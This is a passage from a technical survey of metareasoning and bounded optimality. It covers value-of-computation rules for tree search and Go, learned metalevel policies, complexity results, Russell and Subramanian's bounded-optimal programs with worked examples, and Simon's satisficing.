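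Hay and colleagues point out that a simulation usually takes the same amount of computation whether the move turns out well or badly, and that only the move the program finally plays has utility. A bandit rule therefore gives too few simulations to moves that currently look weak, even when simulating them again would be useful. It also doesn't specify when to stop, because bandit theory assumes that the pulls go on forever.

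If the machines in a bandit problem are independent and the gambler discounts future winnings at a constant rate, the gambler can play optimally by scoring each machine from its own record alone and always pulling the one with the highest score. Metalevel problems lack this property. Hay and colleagues give an example in which no such score can exist. One action is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, a second is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal chance, and a third has a known value. The agent can find out exactly what the first or second action is worth, but each time it does so, it subtracts 0.2 from its payoff. The table gives the expected value of each first step if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

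| Value of the third action | Stop now | Examine the first action | Examine the second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

When the third action is worth 0, the agent should start by examining the first. When the third is worth 1, it should start with the second, because it can take the third action if the second proves to be worth only 0.25. The first two actions are the same in both cases, so scores based on each action alone can't give the right order in both.

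Tuisov shows which approximations turn the value of computation into UCT. UCT treats the choice at every position in the tree as a separate problem and replaces the expected improvement with an optimistic estimate of each move's value. This estimate takes little computation, but it ignores the chance that a discovery deep in the tree will affect the program's next move.

### How much the best policy computes

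An agent's expected cost of computing shouldn't exceed the value of perfect information. Hay and colleagues proved that, under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the two-term example, this bound is 0.25/0.05 = 5 computations, and the best policy averages 1.5.

The bound applies only to the average. Suppose that one action succeeds half the time and that another has a success rate equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. Each simulation of the second action succeeds or fails at its true rate and lowers the agent's utility by 0.005. The best policy is to simulate until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. The first two simulations give opposite results 44% of the time, which puts the agent back where it started. The agent needs 3.6 simulations on average, but in about 2% of cases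 it still has no answer after ten, and no fixed number is always enough. In rare cases, the simulations lower utility by more than perfect information was worth at the start. Continuing is still right, because stopping would not recover the utility already lost.

For some problems there is a firm limit. Suppose that the second action's success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and that the first action's rate is λ. After n simulations, one more improves the decision by at most λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3). This figure falls as n grows, so once it is below c, the myopic policy would stop now and in every state that could follow. Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy then stops too. It therefore never runs more than

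λ(1 − λ)/c − 3

simulations, or 22 if λ is 0.5 and each simulation costs 0.01. They also proved that whenever the myopic policy would run some computation, the best policy would run one as well. The myopic policy can stop too early but never too late.

### The blinkered approximation

Hay and colleagues proposed a compromise between the myopic policy and the full calculation. For each action, the agent finds the best plan assuming it will study only that action from now on, comparing the action with the best current estimate among the others. It then takes the first step of the most valuable plan. They call this policy blinkered because each plan can extend any number of steps ahead but covers only one action.

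The blinkered policy solves the two-term example because both terms concern the same action. It fails when the agent has to study two actions. Suppose that the current best action is worth 10 plus or minus 1, the rival is worth 8 plus or minus 1.5, and learning each unknown term again subtracts 0.05 from the agent's payoff. The rival is better only if the first action is worth 9 and the rival is worth 9.5. Studying only one action cannot change the choice, so the blinkered policy stops. But studying the first action, and then the rival if the first is worth 9, has a net value of 0.05.

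Hay and colleagues tested the policies on random problems with 25 actions whose success rates were unknown. The blinkered policy had lower losses than all the others, including bandit rules with a good stopping rule added. The myopic policy soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice, and lowering the penalty for each simulation helped it little after that.

### Results in Go

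In Go, the program has no reliable prior probabilities for the value of a move, so Hay and colleagues instead calculated an upper bound on the value of more simulations. They used a standard inequality that limits how far an average is likely to shift. The bound for a move is small if its average is far from the value at which the program would change its choice, or if the program has already simulated the move many times.

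They added the rule to Pachi, a strong Go program, but used it only to choose among the immediate moves. Pachi continued to use UCT deeper in the tree, where simulations are meant to improve an estimate rather than to choose a move. If the bound fell below a threshold for every move, the program stopped early and saved its unused simulations for later turns.

On a nine-by-nine board, the new version won 64% of its games against UCT when each side had 10,000 simulations per move. Each setting covered 1,000 games, so chance can't explain the difference. The advantage was largest at medium budgets. With small budgets, stopping early led to weak moves, and with large ones, the saved simulations added little on later turns. Hay and colleagues chose the threshold by trial, and they compared the rule with Pachi's UCT engine, which was not Pachi's strongest engine.

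### Valuing later choices

Under the Go rule, a simulation's value comes only from its effect on the next move. In *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, Sezener and Dayan extend the calculation to later moves. Their example has two rooms, one containing two boxes of money and the other five. You choose a room and then open one box. Each box is equally likely to hold 0 or 10, so without further information either room is worth 5 on average. If you can look inside the boxes once you are in the room, the small room is worth 7.5 and the large one about 9.7.

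The first figure, a static value, assumes no further computation before the later choice. The second, a dynamic value, assumes that the agent will know everything by then. If the agent will do some but not all of the computation, the true value lies between the two. A program can use either value to score simulations, and it then gives credit to those that improve a later choice even if the first move stays the same.

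Sezener and Dayan compared these rules with UCT, the Go rule and other methods in two settings. In random trees with 128 endpoints, the static version had the lowest losses when the endpoints' values were correlated, and tied with one other method when they were not. In a small version of peg solitaire, the static version did best with few simulations, and the dynamic version did as well as Thompson sampling with many. Thompson sampling draws a random value for each option from the program's current beliefs and tries the option with the highest draw. The new rules take longer to calculate than UCT, so Sezener and Dayan recommend them mainly where simulations are slow.

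*A Bayesian Approach to Online Planning* (2024) applies Thompson sampling to whole branches of the tree, using value estimates from neural networks. It gives the first guarantee for this kind of search that holds after a finite number of simulations.

### Learning a metalevel policy

A program can also learn from practice which computations to run. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues start from the observation that the benefit of a computation usually lies between two quantities that are easier to calculate. The myopic value is too low because it ignores later computations, and the value of perfect information is too high because it assumes that the agent will learn everything. Their program estimates the value of a computation as

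w1 × (myopic value) + w2 × (value of knowing everything) + w3 × (value of knowing everything relevant to this computation) − w4 × (cost)

Here the myopic value leaves out the cost. The first three weights add up to 1, and w4 is at least 1 to allow for the cost of later computations. This leaves three weights free to vary, few enough that the program can find good values by trying different settings on practice problems.

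Suppose w1 and w2 are 0.5, w3 is 0 and w4 is 1.5. In the two-term example, the first computation has a myopic value of 0 before costs, and knowing everything is worth 0.25. The estimate is 0.125 − 0.075 = 0.05, so the agent runs the first computation. If the first term turns out to be −1.5, both values are 0 and the agent stops. If it is +1.5, both values are 0.5 and the agent continues, just as the best policy would.

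Callaway and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of problem. In the first, the agent had to predict a yes-or-no outcome and could gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, with a penalty for each. The learned policy scored at most 5.2% below the best possible. Across the penalties at which the best policy gathered more than one piece, it scored 20% above the myopic policy on average. When they fitted the formula to exact values, the weight on perfect information fell from 0.76 at the lowest penalty to 0 at the highest. When the penalty is high, the agent will run at most one computation, so the myopic value is correct.

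In the second test, the agent chose among two to five actions with unknown success rates. In the third, it planned a route through a branching tree and could uncover the reward at any point for a deduction from its score. The table gives the average score after subtracting the cost of computation. For the route task, the score is per move.

| Policy | Choosing an action | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
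| Best possible | 0.660 | – |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Learned | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Standard deep reinforcement learning | 0.58 | – |
| Compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

Callaway and colleagues could calculate the best policy for routes only in the two smallest sizes of tree, because the calculation would have taken more than six hours for larger trees. In those two sizes, the learned policy reached 98.4% of the best policy's score. The researchers also had to adapt the blinkered policy for this test, because one reward can affect several routes.

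These scores leave out the time an agent needs to choose its computations. Callaway and colleagues included this time in another example, in which an emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits badly, so the manager should evacuate if the chance of severe damage is above 5%. The manager's initial estimate is 10%. One simulation without severe damage lowers it to 5%, where both choices are equally good, and a second such simulation lowers it to 3.3%. The myopic estimate of the first simulation's value is therefore zero.

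With 30 cities, the program took about three milliseconds to choose a simulation, while each simulation took at least 15 minutes. Even when Callaway and colleagues counted each choice as taking 3.6 seconds, the program did better than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities. The result leaves out training time, and this omission is reasonable only if the manager will use the policy many times. The method also needs an accurate model of what each computation might reveal, and the time needed to calculate the value of perfect information exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

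Learning can also start from an existing rule. In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay used reinforcement learning to improve UCT. The resulting policies beat UCT at the board game Hex when the number of simulations was small.

Two recent projects apply learned control to larger systems. *When to Plan* (2026) trains a controller to choose between quick reactions and deliberate planning over a whole task, instead of treating each decision separately. *DeepJEPA* (2026) builds the choice of how much to compute into a world model, a neural network that predicts the effects of an agent's actions. A planner uses the network to compare many possible sequences of actions, and the network can refine each predicted step up to four times. It continues if the predicted improvement from the next refinement exceeds a set threshold.

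That rule is myopic, and it has a second weakness. *DeepJEPA* defines the value of a refinement by its effect on the planner's decision, but trains the network on how much each refinement reduces its prediction error. The network may therefore spend computation improving predictions without changing the plan.

### When the world moves during planning

The metalevel process of Hay and colleagues assumes that the world does not change while the agent computes. But a drone drifts while its planner runs, and a sandstorm may be approaching a Mars rover. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), Lin, Kolobov and colleagues combine the state of the world and the planner's internal state into one state. At each step, the agent either takes the action its current plan recommends or lets the planner run a little longer. Running the planner longer may incur a penalty, and the agent may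 move in the meantime.

The metareasoning gap measures how much an agent could gain from metareasoning. It is the expected cost of following the initial rough plan divided by the expected cost under the best possible metareasoning. The second cost can't be calculated, but replacing it with the cost of the best plan when thinking adds no cost gives an upper bound on the gap. The experiments used four kinds of grid world in which winds push the agent around.

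| Grid world | Cost of initial plan | Cost of best plan | Upper bound on gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stays in place while thinking | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
| Same, but thinking and acting are very costly at the start | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
| Wind carries the agent while it thinks | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
| Same, with an extra wind toward the goal | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

Lin and colleagues' method uses a planner that keeps an upper bound on the cost of each action. The method assumes that the next round of thinking will lower each bound by no more than the last round did, and it values that round myopically. In the first world, it beat simple rules, such as thinking for a fixed number of rounds, even when those rules used their best settings. It also did well in the second world.

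The method gained little in the third world. The wind pushed the agent into unfamiliar positions, where it stopped to think, and the wind then pushed it farther away. The best approach was to think for one to three rounds at the start and then move. The method did much better in the fourth world, where an agent that had drifted off course could recover, even though the gap at the starting point was smaller. That gap therefore does not fully predict how useful metareasoning will be. Lin and colleagues also tried looking several rounds ahead, but prediction errors accumulated and this version performed poorly.

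### How hard the metalevel problem is

Lin and colleagues proved that solving their metalevel problem takes time at most polynomial in the time the planner needs to finish. Researchers often describe optimal metareasoning as intractable, so this result sounds encouraging. In the proof, they run the planner to the end, record each of its internal states, and pair each one with every state of the world. With 1,000 internal states and 100 world states, the result is an ordinary decision process with 100,000 states, which standard methods can solve in polynomial time.

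They also proved that the problem is P-complete for a fixed planner that finds the best plan in polynomial time. P-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and researchers doubt that using many parallel processors can dramatically speed up solving them. The proof takes an ordinary planning problem and adds states in which the agent can think without penalty until it has the best plan.

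Lin and colleagues still consider optimal metareasoning impractical, for three reasons. It takes appreciably longer than the planning it is supposed to control, so the agent would also have to reason about how much time to spend on metareasoning, which starts a regress. Setting up the metalevel problem may require running the planner to the end, which leaves nothing to decide. And the agent would have to know in advance how its planner will progress.

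Others had already found much harder metareasoning problems. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, studied an agent that divides its time among several tasks and knows exactly how much each will improve. Allocating the time is NP-complete if some tasks improve only after a slow start, but solvable in polynomial time if every task has diminishing returns.

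They also considered an agent that must choose one option and has limited time to examine them. In their example, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three sites. The best policy is to test the silver site first, then the gold site if there is silver and the copper site if there isn't. Finding the best first test is NP-hard even when each option has at most one test with two possible results. If the tests instead help the agent identify its situation, the problem can be PSPACE-hard, which researchers believe is harder.

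These results are consistent with those of Lin and colleagues, whose planner follows a single fixed sequence of steps while the agent decides only when to pause it. Conitzer and Sandholm's agent also chooses which computation to run, which creates many more possible states. If each of 20 options can be unexamined, good or bad, there are about 3.5 billion possible states, though the list of options would fit on a page. Conitzer and Sandholm also measure time relative to the length of the problem's description, while Lin and colleagues measure it relative to the planner's full running time, which may itself be exponential. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* cites Lin and colleagues for the claim that optimal values of computation are intractable, but hardness results like Conitzer and Sandholm's support that claim better.

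Conitzer and Sandholm left open what happens when each computation lowers the agent's payoff instead of counting toward a limit. Economists have studied a closely related problem, in which Pandora can pay to look inside boxes and keeps the contents of one. Martin Weitzman showed in 1979 that a simple score for each box gives the best policy if she must open a box before taking it. However, an agent can usually act without examining its choice. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Fu, Li and Liu, 2022) proves that finding the best policy is NP-hard if Pandora can take a box unopened. It also gives a polynomial-time method that comes as close to the best expected payoff as the user specifies. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) uses the hardness result from Fu and colleagues, shows that the best policy always has two phases, and gives a similar approximation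 method.

Some metalevel problems may require little looking ahead. In *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, Godara and Alemán (2024) studied a player who chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payout rates and can give up some reward to think further ahead before each choice. The number of metalevel states grows exponentially with the number of rounds. They proved that the best policy never includes thinking that leaves the next choice unchanged, which let them rule out most of the states. The theorem relies on each step of thinking in their model having only one possible result, unlike learning a term in the two-term example.

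Even then, they had to limit how much the player could think in each round. Raising the limit from one step to eight made no difference to their results with two machines. Godara and Alemán attribute this to the low chance of reaching any particular situation many rounds ahead, so planning for it is worth little.

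## Bounded optimality: the best program for a given machine

Metareasoning takes time too. An agent could first work out how much metareasoning is worth doing, but that calculation also takes time.

### The regress

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. The basic problem is to pick a sum. Picking well takes thought, so the person also faces a larger problem, whose options include different ways of thinking about the sum. Choosing among those ways also takes thought, which creates a third problem, and so on without end.

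Economists face the same difficulty. John Conlisk proposed replacing a decision problem P with a problem F(P) that includes the cost of deliberation. Das (2006) points out in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* that solving F(P) is also costly, so in theory the decision-maker should consider F(F(P)), then F(F(F(P))), and so on. Most researchers stop at F(P) and assume it is close enough.

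In 1991 Barton Lipman proved that the sequence of problems converges to one that includes every option for acting and for deliberating, though typically only after uncountably many steps. Thorstad objects that this final problem is far from any that a limited agent faces. Philippe Mongin found that another model has a solution only if the agent's deliberation leads to the same action in every state of the world, which would make the deliberation pointless.

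Another proposal, from the philosopher Jon Elster, is to stop deliberating at some level and accept whatever is satisfactory. Thorstad replies that the agent must still decide what counts as satisfactory and in what order to examine its options, and it may have to deliberate about both.

### How much to spend at the metalevel

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, asked the narrower question of how an agent should divide its resources, such as time, between metareasoning and carrying out the solution. This question has a definite answer in simple cases.

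Suppose that t seconds of metareasoning improve the result by 1 − e^(−kt), because the agent finds a better way to tackle the problem. Each of those seconds also lowers the value of the result by c, because it leaves less time for the solution itself. The net gain is

1 − e^(−kt) − ct

which is highest at t = ln(k/c)/k. If c is at least as large as k, the agent shouldn't do any metareasoning.

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the agent should spend 9.16 seconds at the metalevel, for a net gain of 0.23. If c doubles to 0.08, the best time falls to 2.23 seconds and the net gain falls to 0.02.

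Working out this division takes time too. Horvitz and Breese considered problems simple enough for the agent to do it in constant time, so the designer can subtract a fixed amount. If the calculation takes half a second, it lowers the gain in the first case from 0.23 to 0.21. In the second case it subtracts 0.04, more than the whole gain, so the agent would have done better to start on the solution at once. But if the agent does the calculation to learn this, it has already spent the half second. Its designer could instead do the calculation beforehand and leave metareasoning out of the program.

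### Choosing among programs

Russell and Subramanian generalize this idea. In their approach, the designer looks for the best program, and the program's running time includes everything it does at any level.

They begin with the agent function, which specifies what the agent does at every moment, even while it is still thinking, given everything it has perceived so far. Running a program l on a machine M produces one such function, written Agent(l, M). The feasible functions are those that some program can produce on that machine:

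Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that M can run }

Feasibility is much stricter than computability, because some program must give the right output at the right moment, not just eventually. A chess program that always finds the right move but takes far too long doesn't produce the perfectly rational agent function for tournament chess, because it would still be searching when it lost on time.

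The value of a program, V(l, M, **E**), is the expected utility of what happens when M runs it in a set of environments **E**, weighted by their probabilities. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest value:

l_opt = argmax over programs l that M can run of V(l, M, **E**)

The utility function belongs to the designer's problem, and the program need not contain any representation of it.

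A machine with finite memory always has a best program. Eight megabytes hold about 67 million bits, so the machine can store at most about 2^67,000,000 different programs. Most don't play legal chess, but Russell notes that one, or a small group of equally good ones, must do better than the rest.

This definition ends the regress. If a program spends three seconds deciding what to compute, it acts three seconds later, and its value already reflects the delay. A program that skips this step is evaluated in the same way. Neither has to prove that it is the best, so no further level of reasoning is necessary.

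Thorstad also ends the regress by judging the agent from outside, but he judges actions and ways of deliberating separately. Each is rational if it maximizes expected utility, which for a way of deliberating includes the time and effort it takes. Someone looking for a hotel within five miles of a conference might pass up an excellent room six miles away and later book a mediocre one. Thorstad would say that the search method may have been rational even though the booking was not. Russell and Subramanian would ask only whether another program would do better on average over all the bookings it might have to make.

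### Three kinds of time pressure

To prove that a program is bounded-optimal, a designer has to specify the machine and its tasks precisely. Russell and Subramanian chose a simple machine that has a set of decision procedures, each with a fixed running time and expected quality. A program is a list of these procedures. The machine runs them in order on the same input, and when the list or the available time ends, it takes the action returned by the best procedure it has completed. Each decision is an episode that doesn't affect the next one, so the program that does best on a single episode is also the best in the long run.

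The table gives the value of running each of three procedures alone under four kinds of time pressure. The procedures come from Russell and Subramanian's example, except that the first has a quality of 0.3 instead of 0.2. In the last column, the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds.

| Procedure | Quality | Running time | Deadline at 6 s | Time cost of 0.05 per second | Time cost of 0.09 per second | Deadline between 0 and 10 s |
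|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 2 s | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Second | 0.5 | 5 s | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.7 | 7 s | 0 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

When the deadline is fixed, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. With a deadline of 6 seconds, that is the second procedure.

**Time cost.** The best program again runs a single procedure, the one with the highest quality after subtracting the cost of its running time. This is the third procedure at a cost of 0.05 per second and the first at 0.09, with the switch at 0.08. The second procedure is not the best at any time cost, although it is the best for every deadline from 5 seconds up to 7.

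When the deadline is stochastic, the best program may run several procedures. Russell and Subramanian assume that a signal announces the deadline and that the agent can then act immediately. They leave aside deadlines that come without warning, as when a researcher keeps improving a paper until someone else publishes first.

With a deadline between 0 and 10 seconds, the best program runs the first procedure and then the second. They finish after 2 and 7 seconds, so the program's value is

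0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30

The first term covers deadlines between 2 and 7 seconds, and the second covers later ones. The best single procedure is worth only 0.25. Running the first procedure delays the second by two seconds but gives the agent a result to act on if the deadline comes early. If the first procedure had a quality of 0.2, as in the original example, the two effects would cancel exactly and the sequence would also be worth 0.25.

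To find the best sequence, the designer can add up the improvements. If procedure i follows procedure k and finishes at time t, it adds

(q_i − q_k) × P(deadline after t)

In the example, the first procedure adds 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the second adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Running the third after both would add nothing, because it would finish after 14 seconds. Russell and Subramanian proved that there is always a best sequence that runs the procedures in order from lowest to highest quality. Dynamic programming can then build this sequence one procedure at a time. The number of steps this takes is proportional to the total running time of the procedures multiplied by the square of their number. If the deadline has a uniform or exponential distribution, the number of steps doesn't depend on the running times.

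The designer does all this work before the agent starts. The resulting program contains no metareasoning, since the machine only follows a list.

### A simulated mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian tried the method on a simulated mail sorter. The machine reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to the right bin before the next one arrives. If it hasn't read the zip code by then, it sends the letter to a reject bin.

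A real mail sorter of the time used a single neural network. Russell and Subramanian gave their simulated sorter 40 networks to choose from, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed that a network running for t seconds reads a proportion 1 − e^(−0.9t) of zip codes correctly, which is 59% after one second, 93% after three and 99% after five. There are about a trillion ways to choose an ordered sequence from 40 networks, but dynamic programming finds the best one in about 1.3 million steps.

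They compared the best sequence with the best single network and with two rules of thumb. One rule picks the network whose running time equals the average time between letters. The other picks a network that finishes before the next letter arrives 90% of the time. The score combined accuracy, the share of letters rejected and the speed of sorting.

The best sequence and the best single network both scored highest at about six letters a minute, where the sequence scored about 7% higher without faster hardware. When letters arrived more slowly, the sequence still did better because it rejected fewer of them. The 90% rule did badly when letters came three seconds or less apart, but almost matched the best single network at slower rates. The rule based on the average did well only when letters came two seconds or less apart.

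In another test, letters arrived every 20 seconds on average, and the researchers changed only how much the intervals varied. More variation hardly affected the best sequence, but it widened the gap between the sequence and the best single network.

The size of the advantage depends on the assumed accuracy curve, which rises so steeply that most networks that run for more than six seconds are almost equally good. The designer in the simulation also knew the exact running times, accuracies and distribution of arrivals.

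### One program for every deadline

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, because a small change in the machine or the deadlines can make a different program the best. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a weaker property, modeled on how computer scientists compare algorithms. Computer scientists usually ignore constant factors in running time, so they don't count doubling an algorithm's speed as a fundamental improvement.

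Let n measure the complexity of an environment, and let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l gets on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is a constant k such that, for all sufficiently large n and every rival program l′,

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

where kM is a machine k times as fast as M. In other words, a faster machine is all the program needs to match any rival. Giving the program k times as long on the same machine wouldn't be equivalent, because the utility of an action may depend on when the agent takes it.

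A universal program has this property for a family of time pressures, such as every possible deadline. Russell and Subramanian built one using the doubling construction for contract algorithms. The designer finds the best program for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, then joins these programs together.

None of the three procedures can finish in one second. The first is best when the limit is two or four seconds, and the third is best when it is eight. The universal program therefore runs the first procedure twice and then the third. On a machine four times as fast, it has an answer of quality 0.3 after half a second and one of 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. At every moment, the result it has ready is at least as good as what any program could have ready on the original machine.

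The comparison is less favorable if both programs run on the same machine. The table gives their values when the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds.

| Program | Original machine | Machine four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Universal program | 0.24 | 0.575 |
| Best program for these deadlines and this machine | 0.30 | 0.595 |

On the original machine, the universal program loses 20% of the value, partly because it runs the first procedure twice. On the faster machine, it loses about 3%. The loss can be much larger for a particular deadline. If the deadline is always 7 seconds, the universal program scores 0.3 on the original machine, while running the third procedure alone scores 0.7.

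The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal announces the deadline, the program can run until the signal comes. When there is a time cost instead, no signal comes, and the right moment to stop depends on the cost. Russell and Subramanian therefore give the program an aspiration level, a preset quality at which it stops searching. They set this level to the quality that the best program for that time cost reaches on the original machine.

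When each second of computation reduces net value by 0.05, the aspiration level is 0.7, so the universal program on the faster machine stops after 2.75 seconds. When each second reduces it by 0.09, the level is 0.3, and the program stops after half a second with a net value of 0.255. This is more than the 0.12 that the best program gets on the slower, original machine, as the theorem guarantees. But if the program had continued until the third procedure finished, its net value would have been 0.45. It stopped too soon because the designer calculated the aspiration level for the original machine.

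### Learning the procedures

A designer rarely knows the exact quality of each procedure. Russell and Subramanian therefore considered a learning algorithm that finds one procedure for each running time from practice episodes and estimates how good it is. Two kinds of error can lower the value of the final program:

- A learned procedure may fall short of the best one with the same running time, by at most ε.
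- The estimate of its quality may be wrong, by at most ε_q.

If the designer builds the best-looking program from these estimates, its value satisfies

V(l_opt) − V(l) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

The second error counts twice because the designer may overestimate the chosen program and underestimate a better one. If ε is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.01, a learner that could ideally reach 0.30 is guaranteed to reach at least 0.26.

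This guarantee can fail if the practice episodes are misleading. For a given procedure, let δ and δ_q be the probabilities that the two kinds of error exceed their limits. Russell and Subramanian state that the bound holds with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of procedures in the best program. If both probabilities are 1% and the best program has two procedures, the bound holds with probability greater than 96%. Counting all three candidates would be more cautious, because the construction compares the estimates for all of them, and would lower the figure to 94%.

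If quality is measured between 0 and 1, then by a standard bound, estimating one procedure's quality to within 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 26,500 practice episodes. The designer needs further episodes to learn the procedure. The theorem also assumes that the running times and the distribution of deadlines are known, and that future episodes resemble those in training.

### If the designer expects the wrong tasks

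A program is bounded-optimal only for a particular set of tasks, and Das objects that designers often can't tell which tasks to expect. An agent may also start with completely wrong beliefs about its environment.

Suppose the designer of the three-procedure agent expects deadlines between 0 and 10 seconds, but they fall between 0 and 20. The designer's program, which runs the first procedure and then the second, is worth 0.40. The best program for the actual deadlines runs the first and then the third, and is worth 0.49.

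Extending the program to run all three procedures in order would have recovered most of this loss. The extended program is worth 0.46 with the longer deadlines, and with the shorter ones it is worth 0.30, the same as the program the designer chose. Russell and Subramanian proved that adding a better procedure at the end never lowers a program's value under a stochastic deadline. So when several programs do equally well on the tasks a designer expects, it makes sense to choose the one that does best if those expectations are wrong.

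One way to try to avoid choosing a set of tasks is to consider every environment that a computer program could generate, as Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI does. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes how AIXI gives an environment whose program is ℓ bits long a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler environments count for more. But the lengths depend on the choice of reference computer, and the ideal version of AIXI does not account for the agent's own computation. Hutter also studied versions that limit the length and running time of the agent's policies.

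Das instead recommends testing programs on the problems they would have to solve in use. This replaces a guess about the tasks with evidence, although the evidence may go out of date.

The dependence on tasks can also help explain human behavior. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, use bounded optimality for this purpose and note that any claim of optimality is relative to the environment to which the agent has adapted. John Anderson and Lael Schooler, for example, argued that forgetting is optimal because people become less likely to need a piece of information over time. A person whose memory suits everyday life may then do badly on a laboratory test in which old and new facts matter equally. An observer who considered only the test would wrongly conclude that the person's memory was poorly designed.

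### If nobody can find the best program

Optimizing over programs spares the agent an impossible calculation, but someone else may have to do one that is just as hard. Das accepts that bounded optimality shifts the work to the designer, but argues that the designer is better placed to do it because the program only has to be designed once. If designing the mail sorter's program took an hour, and the machine then sorted six letters a minute for a year, the design time would be about a millisecond per letter.

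For more complicated agents, the design problem may be too hard to solve. John Binder showed that even for simple lists of procedures, any method must look up an exponential number of values in the worst case if the deadline can have an arbitrary distribution. Designers of larger systems face further difficulties, including the hard problems of dividing time that Conitzer and Sandholm identified.

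*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a long process of adaptation could find the program instead, in the case of the human mind. Some psychologists hold that people use simple rules that balance the quality of a decision against the effort of making it, and that evolution supplied the rules. The paper formulates the search for a suitable set of rules as a computational problem and proves it intractable. It finds the same for two other theories, which hold that people satisfice with a toolbox of simple rules, or that the mind consists entirely of specialized modules. All three theories therefore move the difficulty from the mind to evolution without removing it.

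Lewis and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using optimization as a tool for the scientist, without claiming that the person being studied carries it out. The scientist can calculate the best program for a small model of a task and compare it with what people do, but this leaves open how people came to have such a program.

Intractability results of this kind concern the worst case, so a designer may still find a good program for a particular machine. Russell and Subramanian give polynomial-time methods for some restricted cases. Das concludes that designers should use the best program they know of, even if they can't prove that it is optimal. Under bounded optimality, they can still compare two programs by running both on the same machine and the same tasks, but they can't learn from this how much better an undiscovered program might be.

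### If the machine changes

Running the three procedures on a machine twice as fast has the same effect as doubling the time before every deadline. For deadlines between 0 and 10 seconds, the best program therefore changes from running the first procedure and then the second to running the first and then the third. Keeping the old program yields 0.40 instead of 0.49. A cap on running time can also change which program is best, even on the same hardware.

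A much smaller change to the machine can also change which program is best. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a newspaper company that must plan delivery routes in three cities before its trucks leave at 5 a.m. With five hours of computing, the company does best to spend three hours on the first city and two on the second, saving 2.5 in total. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third city and save 4. A computer 20% faster would have the same effect as the extra hour, so the company should then drop the first two cities and work only on the third.

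Russell and Subramanian speculated, without proof, that asymptotically bounded-optimal designs would be stable over fairly wide changes in speed if the machine were neither very small nor powerful enough to compute perfect decisions. They also expected that a learning agent with too little memory might have no stable best program and would have to keep rewriting itself as its program became obsolete.

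Stored results can change what a machine can do even if its speed and memory stay the same. Russell and Subramanian's simple machine resets after every episode, so it can't reuse earlier work. *From Grind to Grasp* instead measures how much additional input an agent needs, starting from its current state, to reach a given quality within a given amount of computation. An agent that has already worked out how its environment behaves may need much less additional input than an identical machine without those results.

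The best program also depends on what else the machine has to do. Das imagines an agent that trades shares for its owner and also pays the mortgage. A program that is best for both jobs together may trade worse than one that uses the whole machine for trading. Testing each skill separately could therefore make a well-designed general agent look badly designed.

More computing power can leave agents worse off when they interact. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. If players with unlimited computing power play a known number of rounds, betrayal in every round is the only stable outcome. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that almost complete cooperation can also be stable if each player's program has few enough internal states relative to the number of rounds. Russell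 and Subramanian regard this as essentially a result about bounded optimality, with a limit on memory instead of speed.

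## Stopping when the answer is good enough

Designers often can't find the bounded-optimal program. Herbert Simon's alternative, satisficing, requires much less knowledge. The agent examines options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough, without working out whether more searching would be worthwhile.

### Aspiration levels

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) gives the example of someone selling a house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. This is the seller's aspiration level, and the seller takes the first offer that reaches it. The seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or reject each before seeing the next.

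Simon thought that chess players do something similar, looking for a move that leads to a clearly won position instead of scoring every position. He tried this on two positions from the middle of a game. Eight moves by each side allow about 10^24 continuations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100.

When an option has several features, such as a job's salary and climate, the agent can set an acceptable level for each without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

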